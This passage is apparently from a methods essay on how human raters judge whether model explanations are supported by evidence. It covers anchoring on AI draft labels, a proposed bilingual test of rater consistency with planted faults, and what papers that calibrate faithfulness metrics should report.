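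Thakur and colleagues then had another person judge 537 of the disputed sentences without help. This person agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original judge, both when the judge had worked from scratch (51% to 31%) and when the judge had overruled GPT-4o's verdict while editing (52% to 37%). But this was only one person, who rated half of the sentences fully supported, so some of the agreement may reflect a leniency shared with GPT-4o rather than better reading. The check also left out sentences on which the original judge and the model already agreed, so it can't show how many of the extra matches were mistakes copied from the model.

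People made mistakes when they judged from scratch. Some missed support in the middle or at the end of a passage. One judge rated a sentence about Taylor Swift dating Harry Styles as fully supported, though the passage didn't back it up, perhaps because the judge remembered the relationship. A model's draft verdict could prompt a second look in such cases, but every rater who saw the draft would also see the model's mistakes.

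A randomised trial would separate these effects better. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran something close to one on a more subjective task. They recruited 410 online workers to label the themes in quotes from community conversations, with or without a model's suggestions. The workers readily took the suggestions, which significantly changed the mix of labels. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but most groups that received them felt more confident. When the researchers scored the model against the labels it had influenced, its measured performance rose significantly. Labelling themes leaves more room for interpretation than judging whether evidence supports a claim, so the effect on support ratings may be smaller.

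Agreement between experts is also hard to interpret when they all review the same draft labels. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts reviewed a model's labels for 25 records of AI reasoning. They agreed with the model on 95.7% of labels and with each other on 92.6%. The paper treats the higher figure as a sign that the model performs within the range of human experts, but all three had started from the model's labels. If each expert either accepted or rejected each label, these figures imply that they agreed mainly on which labels to accept. When one expert rejected a label, a second expert also rejected it only about one time in seven.

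Showing raters a model's draft judgements doesn't always raise agreement. Raters who saw GPT-4's suggested faults in story summaries often disagreed with each other. A safer procedure is for raters to record their own verdict before seeing the model's, then decide whether to change theirs. Including some deliberately wrong drafts would show how often raters copy the model.

### A test across languages

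Researchers could combine several of these methods to test whether raters keep the same standard in two languages. Suppose they recruit 12 raters who read English and Korean equally well and collect 80 explanations with their passages. Models write half of the explanations in English and half in Korean, and professional translators produce the other versions, so neither language has all the translations. A bilingual checker confirms that each claim has the same support in both versions.

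Each rater judges the same 80 explanations twice, four weeks apart. Sixty change language between rounds, 30 from English to Korean and 30 from Korean to English. The other 20 stay in the same language, ten in each, to show how much a rater's scores vary when the text doesn't change. Half of the raters get the opposite assignment, and each session mixes the languages in random order. Raters record a 1-to-5 score and a flag, and mark the claims they consider unsupported.

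Half of the 60 explanations contain one planted unsupported claim, in the same place in both versions. Some of these claims are true background facts, like the one about the acquittals. Others change a number or turn "may reduce" into "reduces". Several people check the other 30 closely in advance, so that a flag on one of them is probably a false alarm.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
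| A rater's two scores for the same text in the same language | Ordinary variation within one rater |
| Raters' average scores across both languages | Differences in severity |
| The change between languages, averaged over all raters | A shared language effect, including translation problems |
| One rater's change between languages against the average change | A change in that rater's standard with the language |
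| Originals against translations within each language | The effect of translation |
| Scores in round one against round two | Practice, tiredness or drifting standards |
| Flags on planted faults and on sound explanations | Accuracy in each language |

Suppose a rater's scores for the same text have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, based on the 20 repeated texts. A rater's average change over the 60 translated explanations would then have a standard error of about 0.15. If all 12 raters kept the same standard in both languages, their average changes would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. A standard deviation of 0.40 would be good evidence that some raters apply the rubric differently in the two languages. Removing the ordinary variation in raters' scores would leave a standard deviation of about 0.37.

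Twelve raters are too few to estimate precisely how much raters in general differ. The 95% confidence interval around 0.40 would run from about 0.28 to 0.68. Each rater's accuracy is also uncertain. For a rater who catches 80% of 30 planted faults, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. Using more explanations would make the estimates for these 12 people more precise, but finding out how common such changes are would require more raters.

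The work is demanding but feasible. Each rater gives 160 ratings, which would take about 20 hours at the pace of the physicians who rated sentence by sentence. Studies of other questions have already used parts of the design. Bologna and colleagues had each rater alternate between two rating methods, and Li and colleagues had every rater score every item on every scale. The results would apply most directly to bilingual raters, who may judge texts differently from people who read only one of the languages.

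### What a paper should report

Many papers leave out information readers need to judge human ratings used as a calibration target. Krishna and colleagues found 44 papers in which people had rated long summaries. Of these, 33 used several raters per summary, but only 12 reported how well the raters agreed, nine gave details of the instructions or interface, and two released the raw ratings. Bologna and colleagues found that, of 14 studies with expert ratings of medical answers, four reported agreement and one released its ratings.

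A paper that calibrates a faithfulness metric on human ratings should report:

- **The full rubric, in every language that raters used.** It should include the examples, the meaning of each score and the rule for combining faults. *Thomson* cites an analysis of published guidelines in which 77% had at least one flaw, such as an ambiguous definition or an unclear scale.
- **The raters' background and training.** Readers need to know what the raters had studied, which languages they read well, how the researchers recruited them and what happened in any practice round.
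- **What raters saw and could answer.** This includes any model drafts or colleagues' ratings, whether raters could abstain, and how often they did.
- **Agreement for each criterion and language.** The paper should name the statistic and give the share of items at each score. When Rao and Callison-Burch had half of their chatbot conversations labelled a second time, kappa ranged from 0.51 for response length to 0.87 for naturalness, which one overall figure would have hidden.
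- **Every individual rating from before discussion or adjudication.** Other researchers can then calculate a different statistic or find a rater who flagged everything.
- **Results for repeated items.** These should include the number of items, the delay and each rater's consistency, with the two languages kept separate.
- **Results for planted errors.** Detection rates and false alarms show whether raters who agree are also right about the kinds of fault tested.
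- **How much the metric depends on particular raters.** Researchers can set the cut-off again using each rater's verdicts alone and report how many explanations then pass.
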